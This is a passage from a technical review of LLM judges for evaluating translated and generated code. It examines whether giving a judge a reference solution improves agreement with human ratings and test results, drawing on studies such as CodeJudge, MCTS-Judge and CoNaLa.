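Yan and colleagues' BLEU scores show how much the text of the paired programs differs. As a baseline, they scored each source program, unchanged, as if it were the translation. Unchanged C code scored 14.61 out of 100 against the C++ references, although much C code is also valid C++. In Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, unchanged Java scored about 90 on easy Java-to-C++ functions. Yan and colleagues also had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) translate 350 programs into Python. About 49% of the translations ran and produced the expected output, but the average BLEU score was 10.83 and only one translation matched its reference exactly.

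If independent references are the problem, BLEU should do better where the reference is a translation of the source program. It did in the Java-to-C# study by Tran and colleagues, where its correlation with the ratings was roughly twice the 0.28 that Wang and colleagues found. This is consistent with the explanation, but the two studies also differ in other ways, including the languages and the translators, and Tran and colleagues' grading scale may have tied the ratings more closely to the reference.

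Yan and colleagues varied the wording of ChatGPT's prompt and saw no clear positive link between BLEU and the share of translations that worked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because BLEU stayed between 10.6 and 11.1 for all but one of the prompts, which left hardly any variation to correlate. The exception, which had ChatGPT translate each program in pieces, lowered both BLEU, to 7.44, and the success rate, to 23%. CodeBLEU got this case wrong, as the piecemeal translations had the highest average CodeBLEU score.

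The evidence suggests that these references are a poor basis for overlap scores, but not that they would harm an LLM judge, which could in principle recognise that two different programs do the same thing.

### The comparison that is missing

Wang and colleagues did not test their LLM judges with a reference. Their successful judges differ from ChrF++ in that they are large language models, see the source program, have the raters' criteria, and lack the reference, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Experiments that test one judge with and without a reference can isolate the reference's effect, but the main ones concern code generation.

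FFLM shows that leaving out the reference is not enough for a grader to agree closely with human raters. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the candidate's tokens, rather than a written verdict. A faithful candidate should become more probable once the model has read the source program. FFLM combines this difference with a second check, in which the candidate comes before the source program in the prompt. It also gives more weight to improbable tokens. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores was only 29.37, about the same as BLEU's.

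The closest to a controlled comparison is between FFLM and GPTScore. Both ran on davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, because OpenAI's later models don't return the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. GPTScore used the reference as well as the source program, measuring how probable the candidate is given the reference and the reverse. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was higher than FFLM's (34.77 to 29.37), but its Spearman and Kendall correlations were slightly lower. Because the formulas also differ, we can conclude almost nothing about the value of a reference, except that having one wasn't enough to make a weak method work well.

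The prompted judges, none of which had a reference, have correlations ranging from 1 to 81, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. He et al. argue that LLM judges do well on translated code mainly because they can assess functional and semantic equivalence. That may well be right, but Wang et al. didn't measure this ability, since they compared scores only with human opinion.

The large judges also agreed closely with each other, with Spearman correlations between 83 and 91, higher than any of their correlations with the raters. Some of this agreement is expected because three of the four used GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-V2.5 also correlated with the others at 83 or more. These judges probably make some of the same mistakes, so a second judge is a weaker check than a second person.

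The raters could see the reference, which could have led them to reward translations that resembled it. That would have favoured BLEU and the other overlap scores, yet those scores still did badly, which is a reason to take the main result more seriously.

### Code generation in the same study

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on code generation and got very different results. The 50 tasks came from ComplexCodeEval, a benchmark of functions taken from GitHub repositories. The models had to write each function from a prose description, its signature and a list of the project's functions it should use.

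| Grader | Pearson, translation | Pearson, generation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 70.27 | 68.51 |
| METEOR | 31.79 | 65.55 |
| ChrF++ | 34.23 | 64.92 |
| BatchEval | 81.32 | 63.04 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 79.11 | 57.02 |
| BLEU | 28.08 | 55.83 |

METEOR, which matches individual tokens and penalizes scattered matches, came within three points of the best judge and beat every method that used GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues note that these tasks depend more on calling the right functions with the right arguments than on clever algorithms. Comparing the candidate's text with the reference's therefore measures much of what matters. The judges had little information about the projects' own functions.

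The way the tasks were prepared probably helped the overlap scores too. The list of functions to use came from the reference, so every model was given some of the reference's names. A model that used them properly gained overlap almost automatically.

The judges also had less information than in translation. They saw only a prose description, while METEOR used a complete solution by the project's developers. A reference is plausibly more useful here, but one dataset for each task can't establish that.

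### The random-number generator that lost its seed

Wang and colleagues illustrate their results with a small C program that generates random numbers. It starts from a fixed number, the seed, and computes each new value with

```c
seed = seed * seed / 1000 % 1000000
```

The program squares a six-digit number and takes the middle six digits of the result. The seed is 675248 and its square is 455,959,861,504, so the first output is 959861. The program prints five numbers, which are the same on every run.

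The Python translation stores 675248 in a variable called `seed` but never uses it. It gets its numbers from the library function `random.randint(0, 1000000)`, so they change from run to run. The C program can produce values from 0 to 999999, but `randint` can also return 1000000 because it includes both endpoints.

GPT-4o detected that the translation used a different method from the original, but not that the range had changed. It gave the translation 2 for consistency with the source, 3 for readability and 3 overall. The human score was 3.25, and Wang and colleagues present the case as a success for the judge.

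The translation is wrong by the standard of functional equivalence, because the chance that it prints the same five numbers as the C program is about 1 in 10³⁰. Yet both the raters and GPT-4o scored it in the middle of the scale. A user who accepted every translation scoring 3 or more would falsely accept this one, despite the excellent agreement between judge and raters.

The program is on Rosetta Code's *Pseudo-random numbers/Middle-square method* page, together with a Python solution that works differently. The Python version turns the square into a string of 12 digits and cuts out the fourth to the ninth. Both versions print the same five numbers. This makes it possible to check how an overlap score would cope with such a reference. Here is a faithful translation that keeps the C arithmetic:

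```python
seed = 675248
def random():
    global seed
    seed = seed * seed // 1000 % 1000000
    return seed
for i in range(1, 6):
    print(random())
```

The correct translation has a BLEU score of 0.42 against the Python solution, with tokens counted as in the previous section, and the translation with `randint` scores 0.11. BLEU ranks them correctly here because the two Rosetta Code solutions differ in one important line but have much the same layout. Still, 0.42 is low for a correct program. An overlap score can therefore rank translations correctly against an independent reference, but it presumably becomes less reliable as the number of ways to write the program grows.

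### Choosing the better of two translations

Wang and colleagues also asked the judges to compare two translations of the same program and name the better one or declare a tie. Each program had three translations, which made three pairs per program and 150 pairs in all. The judges saw each pair in both orders, for 300 comparisons. The correct answer was a tie if the human scores differed by less than 0.5, a threshold chosen so that about a third of the pairs would be ties.

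| Judge | Accuracy | Reported agreement after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| BatchEval | 65.33% | 21.33% |
| G-Eval | 64.67% | 17.33% |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 57.33% | 13.33% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.00% | 10.67% |
| Llama 2 | 36.00% | 78.67% |
| Random guessing | 33.33% | 33.33% |

The best accuracy, 65.33%, is about twice chance. Some of the errors may come from noise in the ratings, since a small change in one rater's score can turn a tie into a win. Wang and colleagues report that the judges' verdicts often changed when the two translations swapped places, and advise scoring translations one at a time.

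However, the agreement figures behind that conclusion don't fit the accuracies. BatchEval was right in 196 of 300 comparisons, which covered 150 pairs in two orders each. It must therefore have been right in both orders for at least 46 pairs. Two right verdicts on the same pair agree, so its agreement should be at least 46 out of 150, or 31%, but the paper gives 21%. The figures for G-Eval and the single GPT-4o prompt are too low for the same reason.

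The calculation may have counted identical labels, such as "first" in both orders. A low figure would then be a good sign, because a consistent judge switches from "first" to "second" when the translations change places. The accuracies alone are compatible with anything from no changed verdicts to changes in 69% of BatchEval's pairs, so they don't show how much order mattered.

### Human ratings and working code

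The ratings combine correctness with readability, and Wang and colleagues report correlations only for the overall score. A tidy program with one serious mistake and a clumsy program that works might both get a 3. A judge could correlate fairly well with the human raters by recognising good style or spotting obviously broken translations. Some of the translation models had fewer than two billion parameters, so obvious failures were probably common. Agreement might be lower on better models' output, where mistakes are harder to see.

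Newer evaluations tend to grade correctness and naturalness separately. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) measures correctness by running each translation on unit tests and comparing its outputs with the source program's. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) has a separate rubric for how natural the Rust code is. In one of its examples, a "hello world" program translated by C2Rust, an automatic translator, calls C's own printing function and uses C types, so it would score poorly for syntax and types even if it prints the right words. The benchmark recommends that raters study the C code before grading and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it, which gives them a kind of reference for style.

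Wang and colleagues ran none of the 150 translations, so nobody knows how many of the highly rated ones work. Yan and colleagues had earlier compared an LLM's verdicts with execution results. They gave ChatGPT 300 programs from MultilingualTrans that ran and 300 of its own translations that didn't, and asked which could be executed. ChatGPT recognised 292 of the working programs but only 62 of the broken ones, an overall accuracy of 59%. It predicted the programs' output correctly only about 4% of the time. Whether a program runs is an easier question than whether a translation is correct, but ChatGPT was a much weaker model than GPT-4o and wasn't given the source program. The result still shows how lenient a judge can be when it can't run the code.

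Later studies have used LLM judges on translated code for narrower purposes. *When Code Crosses Borders* (2025), a study of security flaws in translations, uses a judge to compare each translation with the original code. The researchers say that seeing the original code makes the judge more accurate than traditional static analysis, which looks for flaws without running the program. They use the judge to help review disputed cases but make the final decision themselves. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes a judge that IBM tuned to match experts' scores on a seven-point scale.

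No one seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' full comparison using newer judges yet. A repeat would be useful because *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges in software engineering, concludes from existing studies that verdicts are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt design.

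## The same judge with and without a reference in CodeJudge and MCTS-Judge

The CodeTransOcean study by Wang and colleagues did not show how a reference affects an LLM judge, because none of its successful judges had one. CodeJudge and MCTS-Judge ran the same judge on the same programs with and without the reference in the prompt. Both deal with code generation, and nearly all the judges are models from 2024 or earlier. Removing the reference usually made the judges less accurate, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, but sometimes accuracy did not change, and a few judges improved.

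### How CodeJudge reaches a verdict

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, wanted a judge that works without tests and doesn't rush to a verdict. Their method has two steps:

1. The LLM reads the task description and the program, works out what the task requires, goes through the program's logic and reports any requirement that the program doesn't meet. The prompt can also include a reference.
2. The LLM reads its own report and decides whether the program is correct. A short script then looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer.

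A second version of CodeJudge gives partial credit. The LLM looks for eight types of problem, and the program loses 5 points out of 100 for a small one (such as a missed edge case), 50 for a logical error and 100 for a fatal error (such as an undefined function). Tong and Zhang used this version only on CoNaLa, where they compared its scores with human ratings. Giving the judge a reference lowered its agreement with those ratings. The results below come from the yes-or-no version, whose verdicts were compared with test results.

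### Four answers to the anti_shuffle task

Tong and Zhang illustrate the problem with `anti_shuffle`, a task to alphabetize the letters in each word of a sentence while keeping the words and spaces in order. The Python reference splits the sentence at the spaces, sorts each word with `''.join(sorted(list(i)))` and rejoins the words. They scored four candidate programs with several graders, including ICE-Score, an earlier method by Terry Yue Zhuo that has an LLM score code from 0 to 4.

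| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | ICE-Score with reference | ICE-Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the inner `''.join` | No | 0.78 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty function | No | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| Reference with a variable renamed | Yes | 0.86 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Builds the words letter by letter | Yes | 0.23 | 3 | 3 |

Without the reference, ICE-Score gave the empty function the same score as a nearly finished program. Adding the reference corrected that but also raised the first candidate to 3, the same score as the correct program that builds its words letter by letter. Tong and Zhang call the first candidate partially correct, which is fair if the score is meant to reflect how much work a developer would need to repair it. But the candidate crashes on every input, because `sorted` returns a list and Python can't join lists as if they were text.

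In their accuracy tests, Tong and Zhang counted only an ICE-Score of 4 as "correct". Under that rule, ICE-Score without the reference would reject all four programs. With the reference, it would accept the renamed copy but still wrongly reject the letter-by-letter version. The reference therefore helped most with the program that looked like it. CodeJudge judged all four programs correctly with and without the reference, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single example chosen by CodeJudge's inventors.

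### Accuracy with GPT-3.5 as the judge

The main comparison used GPT-3.5 and three benchmarks. HumanEval-X has 164 introductory tasks in several languages, and Tong and Zhang used five of those languages. They also took 100 competition problems from APPS. BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical Python tasks that call functions from many libraries. With the plain prompt in the table, the judge answers yes or no straight away. All figures are percentages of verdicts that matched the test results.

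| Method | Reference | HumanEval-X | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Yes | 75.96 | 52.67 | 65.79 |
| Plain prompt | No | 65.15 | 40.33 | 41.67 |
| ICE-Score | Yes | 70.91 | 60.00 | 66.93 |
| ICE-Score | No | 62.47 | 52.00 | 46.49 |
| CodeJudge | Yes | 80.56 | 68.33 | 74.56 |
| CodeJudge | No | 73.13 | 57.00 | 54.56 |

Every method did better with the reference on every benchmark. CodeJudge gained about 7 points on HumanEval-X, 11 on APPS and 20 on BigCodeBench.

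The table also shows how adding a reference compares with adding the analysis step. On BigCodeBench, a reference raised the plain prompt's accuracy by 24 points, while the analysis step raised it by 13. The reference also helped more on HumanEval-X (11 points against 8), but the analysis step helped more on APPS (17 against 12). Tong and Zhang write that CodeJudge without a reference still beats existing methods that have one. Many of their correlations support this, but on HumanEval-X and BigCodeBench, CodeJudge without a reference was less accurate than the plain prompt with one.

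Tong and Zhang conclude that references help more on challenging tasks. I doubt that difficulty is the whole explanation, since references helped much less on the competition problems in APPS than on the tasks in BigCodeBench, which are no harder.

The BigCodeBench result looks different when measured by correlation. (For yes-or-no verdicts and pass-or-fail tests, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients are all the same number.) Removing the reference lowered CodeJudge's correlation with the test results only from 0.39 to 0.32, even though its accuracy fell by 20 points. A judge that simply becomes more lenient can produce this pattern. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are correct:

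| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judge | 17 of 30 | 12 of 70 | 75% | 0.40 |
| More lenient judge | 28 of 30 | 43 of 70 | 55% | 0.32 |

The lenient judge is only slightly worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, but its false acceptances rose from 12 to 43. If most of the programs were correct, a judge that became too strict would get the same scores. Tong and Zhang don't report false acceptances and false rejections separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether the judge became too lenient or too strict.

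Leniency is the likelier explanation, because other research has found that judges without references are lenient. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano et al., 2025) tested eight models on Java and Python functions, and the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong ones. On APPS, though, CodeJudge's correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.15, so GPT-3.5 seemed to get worse at telling those programs apart.

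### Other judge models

The size of the gain depended on the model. These are average accuracies over the five languages of HumanEval-X, calculated from Tong and Zhang's results for each language:

| Judge model | Plain, with reference | Plain, without | CodeJudge, with reference | CodeJudge, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 80.6 | 73.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 62.2 | 62.9 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
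| Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 59.7 | 72.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.7 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 81.7 |

With Llama 3 70B, the best judge of the four, the reference improved CodeJudge by only 2 points and barely helped the plain prompt. With the plain prompt, the small Llama 3 8B did almost 5 points worse when it had the reference, perhaps because it couldn't handle a second program in the prompt.

On harder benchmarks, it is less clear that good judges can do without a reference. On BigCodeBench, the reference raised the correlation between Llama 3 70B's judgments and the test results from 0.30 to 0.44 under CodeJudge. On APPS, the correlation was 0.39 with the reference, but the paper gives two figures without it, 0.15 in one table and 0.36 in another. The 0.15 is identical to GPT-3.5's figure and may be a copying error. If 0.36 is right, the reference made hardly any difference on APPS.

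Evidence from outside programming is also mixed on whether weaker judges gain more from a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models and found larger gains for smaller models, but even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 improved from 79.4% to 84.6%.

### What went wrong in the failures

Tong and Zhang inspected 600 wrong verdicts, many of them on APPS, and sorted them into three groups. In 52.83% the judge had misread the code, for example by describing logic that wasn't there. In 26.42% it had misread the task. In the remaining 20.75% it had required error handling, such as checks for invalid input, that the task didn't ask for.

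The last two percentages can't be shares of exactly 600 cases, because neither would give a whole number of cases. All three match 28, 14 and 11 cases out of 53, so the breakdown may come from a smaller sample. It still gives a useful general picture, with about half the failures concerning what the program does and the other half what it should do. A reference could help with both, but the breakdown doesn't separate the verdicts made with a reference from those made without one.

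### Can more reasoning replace the reference?

In *MCTS-Judge*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to make judges more reliable by having them do much more work on each program. Their judge uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores many possible sequences of steps and spends more time on the promising ones. Each step is a yes-or-no check of one aspect of the program, such as its logic or whether it meets the requirements. At the end of a sequence, the judge combines the majority vote of these checks with an overall assessment.

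The method decides which sequences to trust by simulating test runs, without executing the program. GPT-4o writes test cases from the task description beforehand. The judge model then acts as a code interpreter and works through the program line by line on three of these tests, seven times each. A sequence gets a reward if its verdict agrees with the simulated tests, and sequences with higher rewards are more likely to supply the final verdict.

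With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, removing the reference changed the accuracies as follows:

| Method | BigCodeBench | APPS | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | 45.9 → 34.5 | 42.0 → 46.0 | 62.3 → 52.3 |
| CodeJudge | 63.9 → 41.4 | 53.0 → 47.0 | 72.1 → 57.4 |
| MCTS-Judge | 71.8 → 65.8 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 74.7 → 69.5 |

Without a reference, CodeJudge lost 22.5 points on BigCodeBench and MCTS-Judge lost only 6, which looks like strong evidence that more reasoning can substitute for a reference. ICE-Score's 4-point improvement on APPS means less than it seems to, because the sample had 100 tasks and 4 points is a net change of four verdicts. ICE-Score was also wrong more often than right on APPS, with and without a reference.

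Llama 3.1 8B is one of the more favourable cases for MCTS-Judge. Wang, Ji and colleagues also tested four other judge models, and the next table gives the change on BigCodeBench, in percentage points, when the reference was missing.

| Judge model | Plain prompt | CodeJudge | MCTS-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | -16.5 | -16.3 | -0.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | -16.7 | -17.0 | -10.9 |
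| Codestral 22B | -10.2 | -13.6 | -16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -9.2 | -22.5 | -6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | -1.3 | -13.2 | -5.4 |

Without the reference, MCTS-Judge lost 8 points on average, compared with 11 for the plain prompt and 17 for CodeJudge, but with Codestral it lost more than either of the other methods. With GPT-4o mini, the plain prompt did almost as well without the reference as with it. CodeJudge does more reasoning than the plain prompt but lost more points, so the amount of reasoning isn't all that matters.

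MCTS-Judge is also hard to treat as a test of reasoning alone, because GPT-4o's test cases include the expected outputs. These amount to a partial answer key, written by a stronger model than most of the judges, and the judge still has it without the reference. The key can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o scored only 55% on APPS and 60% on HumanEval-X when it judged by test cases alone. Many BigCodeBench tasks, such as drawing a chart, also have no simple input and output to test. For those, the method rewards a sequence only if all its steps are positive, which might push the judge towards acceptance.

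Models trained to reason before they answer give somewhat cleaner evidence, because they need no tests from another model. Without the reference, OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, lost 4.6 points on BigCodeBench and 3.8 on HumanEval-X, and its score on APPS did not change. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, lost 4.8 points on HumanEval-X, gained 9 on APPS and stayed at 51% on BigCodeBench. That unchanged score is weak evidence because it was low to begin with, but o1-mini judged well with and without the reference. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a comparison of 26 judges on coding tasks, also reports strong results for reasoning models.

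Asking an ordinary model to reason more can make its verdicts less accurate. When Tong and Zhang added step-by-step thinking instructions to CodeJudge, its accuracy on HumanEval-X fell from 81.6% to 78.6% with the reference and from 74.4% to 72.2% without it. In one case, the model working step by step identified the candidate as an empty function, wrote a complete solution of its own, and then judged that "this code snippet" met the requirements and was consistent with the reference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which used task descriptions and no references, likewise found more wrong verdicts when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections.

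No one seems to have repeated the CodeJudge comparison with models from 2026. The closest recent evidence is from physics marking, in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), where all five models tested made smaller marking errors when given the official solution. GPT-5.2's average error fell from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks, while Grok's fell only from 11.2% to 10.1%. Marking physics answers differs from grading code, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models no longer need references.

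### What a reference tells the judge

A reference can help a judge by settling what the task requires and by giving it a worked solution to compare with the candidate. Wang, Ji and colleagues give an example of the first. The task is "Check if two words have the same characters", and the candidate sorts the letters of both words and compares the results. It returns false for "aab" and "ab" because it counts repeated letters. The benchmark ignores repetition, so it marks the candidate wrong.

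DeepSeek-Coder-V2 with the plain prompt accepted the program as a neat test for anagrams. MCTS-Judge rejected it by five votes to three. One of its steps quoted a "formal requirement" about unique characters, which isn't in the task as the paper prints it. A reference solution that compared the two words' sets of letters would have shown what the task required, so the judge wouldn't have had to guess.

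This role might also explain the large gains on BigCodeBench, if the benchmark's descriptions leave more details open. That is speculative, though, and *Clarity Is Not Assumed* counts BigCodeBench among the benchmarks with well-defined tasks.

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, built a judge that could have shown which use of a reference is most valuable. Their system, SWE-Judge, averages the scores of several prompts to GPT-4o mini:

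- One prompt asks directly for a score. It has a version with the reference and a version without it.
- Another has the model reconsider its first score and the reasons for it.
- A third asks whether the candidate is equivalent to the reference.
- A fourth has the model write tests from the task and the reference, then predict whether the candidate would pass.
- The last has the model list the properties that make the reference correct and look for them in the candidate.

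SWE-Judge tries all 57 combinations of two or more prompts on ten programs with known scores and keeps the best one. On APPS, its average correlation with test results was 0.43, compared with 0.15 for ICE-Score. Zhou and colleagues' ablations, in which they remove parts of the system, don't isolate the reference's effect. One uses all the prompts instead of the chosen combination, and the other replaces the whole system with a single basic instruction. Comparing the direct prompt's two versions would be ideal, but the published results don't include their separate scores. The improvement could come from the reference, the tests or the averaging.

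A study of bug fixes at Google comes closer to separating the effect of the requirements from that of the worked solution. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 115 patches that had passed a test for the bug. Its verdicts matched the human consensus 69% of the time when it had the developers' own patch as a reference, and 78% of the time when it had a written list of requirements that an LLM drafted and engineers corrected. This suggests that clear requirements can help a judge more than a solution does. But the human raters used the same corrected lists to reach their verdicts, which gave that version of the judge an advantage. The study also didn't test the judge without either aid, so it can't show how much the developers' patch helped.

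### How much carries over to translation

In translation, the source program already does both of these jobs, though its worked solution is in another language. If the source program compares sets of letters, a translation that sorts them is wrong, and the judge can tell without interpreting a sentence. Likewise, a judge should rarely demand error handling that the source program doesn't have. Nearly half the failures in Tong and Zhang's breakdown were about requirements, and a source program might prevent many of them.

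The other half, in which the judge misread the code, could remain or even get worse, because the judge now has a second program to misread. A reference in the target language might help by making differences easier to spot. If so, we might expect it to help most in languages that the judge reads less well. Tong and Zhang's results don't consistently show this. With GPT-3.5, the reference added 4.5 points in Python and almost 10 in JavaScript, but with Llama 3 70B it added 5.6 points in Python and had a slightly negative effect in Go.

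I suspect a reference adds less in translation than in code generation, perhaps much less when the source program is short and in a familiar language. No published experiment seems to have tested this by running the same LLM judge on translated code with and without a reference. I found none in a non-exhaustive search of preprints, and He and colleagues' survey doesn't mention one.

Researchers who use judges while building translators tend to leave the reference out. In *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (2026), the judge receives the source program, a translation and a proposed change to the translation, and decides whether the change is an improvement. The judge in *Function-to-Style Guidance of LLMs for Code Translation* (2025) scores a translation from 1 to 5 against the source program alone. Its instructions reserve the top score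 for translations that are highly consistent in logic and structure, and give only a 2 to code that works but differs noticeably from the original. Candidate B of the averaging function, which is correct but adds a condition that the C code doesn't have, might score badly on this scale. Removing the reference therefore doesn't remove the preference for surface similarity, because a judge can favor translations that resemble the source program instead.

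Crupi and colleagues expected a reference solution to help their judges substantially, but they withheld it because someone reviewing new code doesn't normally have a correct version. Most translation projects don't have one either, since a company that already had a trusted Java version of its COBOL program wouldn't need to translate it.

Translation between human languages is a closer parallel to code translation than code generation is, because the judge can see the original. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rate translations into five languages. Without a reference, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.80 on average. Adding a reference changed the correlations by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction. This would make sense if the source text supplies most of what a good judge needs, though the parallel is imperfect because a translated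 sentence has no exact equivalent of code passing its tests.

A judge given both the source and a reference may neglect the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that such a judge is using the source only if it follows the source when the source and reference conflict. In the experiments the paper reviews, current LLM judges don't reliably do this. A judge of code might similarly compare the translated Python program with the Python reference, which is easy, and neglect the C program that defines the right answer.

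Recent results on refactoring (reorganizing a program without changing its behaviour) suggest that current models can compare two programs quite well without a third as a reference. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested four models on 226 cases. Of the 41 cases that concerned changes in behaviour, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 40 correctly, and the other three models, including the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, each judged 38 correctly. However, the original and refactored programs are in the same language, so the judge doesn't have to account for differences between languages, such as how C and Python round numbers.

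The missing translation experiment wouldn't be hard to run, because Jiao and colleagues' G-TransEval already has the programs, references and tests it would need. A judge could grade the same translations with the source program alone, the reference alone and both together. Comparing its verdicts with the test results would give separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections for each arrangement.

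## Correct references that mislead a judge in CoNaLa and ComplexEval

A reference usually made the judges in CodeJudge and MCTS-Judge more accurate at predicting whether a program passed its tests. Tong and Zhang got the opposite result when they compared their judges with human ratings on CoNaLa. ComplexEval rewrote weak answers to resemble the reference, and on those answers the reference did slightly more harm than good. Neither study used translated code. Tong and Zhang studied code generation, and ComplexEval covers many kinds of task, including programming. Most of the judges are models from 2024 or earlier.

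### Usefulness ratings on CoNaLa

Most of the Stack Overflow tasks in CoNaLa, such as joining a list of strings, need only a single line of Python. Evtikhiev and colleagues had programmers rate the output of five models, all now obsolete, from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A 4 meant that the code solved the problem, a 3 that it needed slight changes, a 2 that it needed significant changes, a 1 that starting from scratch would be easier, and a 0 that it was irrelevant. The raters saw one snippet at a time and didn't know where it came from. They also rated the references, which were unlabelled, so they couldn't compare a snippet with an official answer.

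These ratings are still in use. *MATCH* (2025), for example, used them to test a new way of scoring code, and Tong and Zhang used them to test their LLM judges. The table gives each judge's Kendall correlation with the ratings, first without a reference and then with one.

| Judge model | Plain prompt | ICE-Score | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.465 → 0.357 | 0.462 → 0.253 | 0.538 → 0.457 |
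| CodeLlama 34B | 0.448 → 0.317 | 0.534 → 0.397 | 0.582 → 0.559 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 → 0.524 | 0.482 → 0.481 | 0.576 → 0.523 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.583 → 0.580 | 0.603 → 0.481 | 0.628 → 0.572 |

All twelve correlations fell, two of them only slightly. The correlation for Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, fell by 0.056 with CodeJudge and 0.122 with ICE-Score. BLEU reached 0.437 on the same data. GPT-3.5 scored higher than BLEU with every method when it had no reference, but lower with the plain prompt and ICE-Score when it had one.

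### Why the correlations fell

Tong and Zhang suggest that the judge focuses on differences between the candidate and the reference and misses that the two do much the same thing. They call this "one plausible explanation" but didn't test it.

CodeJudge's prompt may have contributed. For CoNaLa, Tong and Zhang used the version that deducts points for faults. One of its eight fault types, the use of a different method, is meant to carry no deduction, but the prompt they print leaves it out. The judge then has no harmless category for an unusual approach, and if it labels the approach a "logic error", the program loses 50 points out of 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain prompt and ICE-Score have no list of faults, and with GPT-3.5 they lost more than CodeJudge did.

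Another possibility is that the judges became stricter about correctness, while the raters were grading usefulness. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a task to remove the `None` values from a dictionary, with this answer:

```python
print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))
```

It has one closing bracket too many, and even without that it would also remove zeros and empty strings. It would fail any test, but a programmer could repair it in seconds and might well give it a 3. A reference makes such mistakes easier to spot, so a judge that has one may mark down near misses more than the raters did. ICE-Score's results are consistent with this. With GPT-3.5, a reference raised its correlation with test results on HumanEval-X from 0.349 to 0.475, but lowered its correlation with the usefulness ratings by 0.209. The tasks and candidate programs also differ, so the comparison isn't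 conclusive.

The snippets that raters gave a 4 could help separate the two explanations. If a reference lowered the judge's scores for those, the judge was probably deducting points for harmless differences. If it mainly lowered the scores of snippets rated 2 or 3, the judge was grading real mistakes strictly. Tong and Zhang don't break down the scores this way.

The references themselves may also be at fault. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) found that raters gave them only 3.4 out of 4 on average, so some raters didn't regard some references as full solutions, though the average was well above the roughly 2.4 for the best model, Codex. Still, the references can't be bad enough to explain results like ICE-Score's 0.253, because BLEU, which scores code only by its overlap with the reference, reached 0.437.

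Zhuo's own experiment is harder to reconcile with any of these explanations. It used the same ratings, references and judge, GPT-3.5, but adding the reference changed ICE-Score's Kendall correlation only from 0.556 to 0.554. In Tong and Zhang's rerun, the correlation fell from 0.462 to 0.253. The two papers' figures for BLEU, CodeBLEU, chrF, ROUGE-L, METEOR and RUBY agree to within 0.003, so both almost certainly used the same snippets and the same correlation calculation. The difference must come from something about the judge, such as the version of GPT-3.5, the wording of the prompt or the way a script read the scores from the answers.

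So neither the ratings nor the references can cause a large loss without some contribution from the prompt or the model. The two runs with a reference also differ by 0.301, which is larger than any effect of a reference in the table above and is a reason to be careful with all of these numbers.

When Zhuo also asked the judge to reason step by step, the version with a reference did slightly better than the one without (0.571 against 0.561), but the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

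Each snippet has only about 4.5 grades, and Evtikhiev and colleagues cite research that recommends at least 15 for a stable score. They therefore declined to test any metric on individual snippets, although both later papers ran such tests. Noisy ratings lower every correlation, but they shouldn't favor a judge without a reference over the same judge with one.

### One task or many

Zhuo also compared ICE-Score with test results on HumanEval, using about 20 programs per task, all written by an older OpenAI model. The comparison included two kinds of correlation, and the reference affected them differently.

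Zhuo calculated the example-level correlation separately among the programs for each task, then averaged over the tasks. It measures whether the judge can rank several answers to one problem. Zhuo calculated the corpus-level correlation once, over the pooled programs from all tasks. A judge does well on the corpus-level correlation only if its scores mean the same thing from task to task.

Example-level and corpus-level correlations can differ. Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer to one task a score of 1 and the right answer a 2, then gives the wrong answer to another task a 3 and the right answer a 4. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its example-level Kendall correlation is 1. But its corpus-level correlation is only 0.41, because it scores the wrong answer to the second task above the right answer to the first.

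These are Zhuo's Kendall correlations without and then with a reference:

| Language | Example level | Corpus level |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.427 → 0.388 | 0.330 → 0.412 |
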